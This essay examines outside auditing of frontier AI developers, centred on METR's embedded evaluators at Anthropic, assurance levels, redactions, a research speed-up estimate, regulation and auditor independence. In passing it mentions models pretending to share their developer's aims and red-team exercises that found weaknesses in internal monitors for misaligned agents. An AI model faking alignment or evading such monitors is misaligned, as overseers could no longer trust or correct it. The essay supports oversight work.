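Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it. The researchers assumed that the law would require these audits and that competent regulators would oversee them. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

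### What an outside evaluator needs

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic expects four things of its outside evaluators:

- expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims
- independence, which means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations
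- access that extends to training and safeguards
- freedom to publish

An evaluator who lacks internal access or the freedom to publish may be of little use to the public. An independent expert who sees only the public chatbot can't find out whether the filters also run on contractors' conversations. An expert who has full access but can't publish may help the company, while the public must still rely on the company's own claims.

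METR proposed more specific terms in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Developers would allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and would tell the public about any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may be less frank with a manager in the room.

### Levels of assurance

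Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | The best of current practice |
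| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | Company-level risks are as described, with fewer points taken on trust | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across systems, processes and risks | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Has enough evidence to detect serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

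They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

An AAL-1 auditor who receives altered logs can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) shows how much an evaluator may depend on a company's answers. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its own test results weren't misleading. Such answers are useful because a company takes a greater risk by giving a false written answer than by saying nothing. But METR's added confidence was justified only if OpenAI's answers were true.

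Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because testing only one part can miss a risk elsewhere. They think audit findings should lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, which may happen within days or weeks.

### From public testing to an office in the company

Outsiders can test a public product without anyone's permission, as FAR.AI did when it compared four models. But they usually need the developer's agreement to see what the public can't, such as why an attack failed or how the company uses its models internally. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

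Government institutes have tested some models before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests, which covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. Such tests can find a danger before the public is exposed to it, but they are less useful as a public check if nobody outside sees the results in time. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes' technical report is dated 19 November.

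A reviewer of a risk report examines the developer's argument as well as its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In the updated version of the review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but readers now had a reason not to rely on Anthropic's argument for it. METR also expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response, so a review can lead to a better argument.

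Reviews can also come late. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, about two and three months after the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an outside review but hadn't done so when the report came out, according to thezvi.

Evaluators who work inside a company for a while can test things that never appear in a report. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers can tell how much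 of the case is missing from the public version.

| Check | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the public product | What any customer sees | Internal use, and the reasons an attack failed |
| Government test before release | An early version of the model | Changes that the developer makes afterwards |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's argument and some unpublished evidence | Risks that the developer didn't consider |
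| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff | Whatever is off limits or takes too long to examine |

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

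Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
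| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much as in tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. If it publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a critical one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

The consulting company Accenture joined in September through Faculty, its AI business. Its work includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that evaluators would get access "comparable to an employee's" and that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A month later, only METR had that access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage.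 Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology, which makes it harder to see how it meets Anthropic's requirement of financial independence.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but the work at OpenAI that METR has since listed is narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. This was a real test of a safeguard, much like the one at Anthropic in March, but it was limited to a fixed period. A permanently embedded evaluator could also check whether the company fixed the vulnerabilities.

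The terms of any outside review at OpenAI will matter as much as whether it happens. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

### METR and Anthropic on a twofold speed-up

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated that its use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. A doubling would have crossed a threshold in its policy. METR's central estimate was a speedup of 1.9 times, with a range extending well above 2, so the two seemed to disagree.

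The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

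Anthropic's statement compares the pace of research with and without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the same comparison in the August Risk Report, where Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The speedup from AI can differ from the overall acceleration in progress, which may have other causes, such as better ideas or more staff. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

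METR's estimate can be roughly converted into Anthropic's terms. Let *g* be the current pace divided by the old one, and *s* the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without that share, the pace would be g − s(g − 1), so:

speed-up from AI = g / (g − s(g − 1))

With *g* at 1.9 and *s* at 0.8, the speed-up is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. On these figures, METR and Anthropic can both be right. The speed-up would reach 2 only if *g* were about 2.7, which is inside METR's confidence interval.

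This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, although Anthropic's staff were already using it. If AI had already made the pace 30% faster by then, the current speed-up compared with no AI would be about 2.0 (1.9/(1/1.3 + 0.18)). Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could therefore depend on how much AI contributed before October 2025, which neither figure measures.

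The figures also cover different models. METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised its estimate above the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a model that METR tested in an early form, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR's figure also depends on a later and stronger internal model. A statement about what Mythos 5.2 does can be true even if an unreleased model does more.

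Several other numbers in the debate measure something else again:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Speed of AI research with AI, compared with no AI | Below 2, according to Anthropic |
| A researcher's output with coding agents, compared with no agents | Above 2 |
| Staff members' own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

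The estimate of a researcher's output comes from a note METR (2026) published in July. In the note's simplest model, a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI, and who now produces eight times as much code, becomes about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). The model assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Even if the 2.8 figure is correct, it doesn't mean that AI improves 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress depended equally on researchers and computing power, and only researchers became more productive, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast (2.8^0.5).

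The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that it met the threshold on expected progress, which left only the dispute about whether the doubling had already happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

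### What METR's access added

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Including the unreleased models made that argument much harder to maintain. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and moved away from their earlier view because of the evidence, which is some reason to think they weren't looking for this result.

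METR saw internal benchmark scores, records of computing use, staff surveys and code counts, and conducted about 15 interviews. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. In return for access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress.

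Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument if the worry is that AI is improving too quickly, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress.

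Readers can't check the 80% estimate themselves, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement only to the extent that METR has less reason to mislead them and would admit to being unsure. In this case, METR did admit to being unsure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR disclosed disagreement within its own team.

McCandlish also said that this investigation began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information. How much more of such a report would be public depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories, since a description of what makes research faster might reveal something about a model's architecture.

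### What is binding and what is voluntary

No law requires Anthropic's arrangement with METR, so Anthropic could end it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes an external auditor but is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that breaks the accord may be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty.

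Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require every developer to hire an outside auditor. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, but can do much of the evaluation themselves. The power to inspect may still make developers more careful, even if the Commission rarely uses it.

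Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify developers, which could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would have made it easier to hold careless auditors responsible.

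### Payment and the choice of evaluator

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. METR avoids the most direct form of this conflict of interest by taking no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, including for research and engineering. That help may matter more to METR than a fee would, because it can't do most of its work without access, and a company can stop providing it.

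Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. These rules would help with financial conflicts of interest, but a company that chooses its own evaluator could still pick one it expects to be friendly. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself.

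### Too few experts

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic also uses the comparison with banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

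A small team is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. If the six could examine a random 10% of Anthropic's records, they would have a 10% chance of seeing a problem that appears in only one record, but an 88% chance of seeing one that appears in 20 (1 − 0.9^20). They could therefore learn much more about the company's habits than about rare lapses, which sometimes matter most.

Krell would rather have the six evaluators than none, and wants their number to grow as models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise work in groups, and that the field set up a scheme to accredit auditors. But they also recognise that audits could get worse if the field grows quickly.

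### The security risks of access

The more people who can see a company's secrets, the more people attackers could steal them from. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time, but the incidents show that evaluators are targets.

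Companies can limit the danger without refusing access. The six METR employees work on Anthropic's equipment, and METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. However, the auditor would need a way to check the summaries.

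### False reassurance

People may trust a company more because it has auditors, whatever the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The reported terms of METR's work at Anthropic cover access and publication but don't let METR stop a release. METR's review of the February report came out in May, after Anthropic had relied on the argument that METR found inadequate.

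Published criticism can still change what a company does, and it gives regulators, customers and investors something to act on. It also makes an evaluator's later approval more informative, because approval means little from an evaluator who approves everything. METR's unfavourable review shows that METR does not approve everything, but estimating its error rates would require comparing many of its verdicts with what later came to light.
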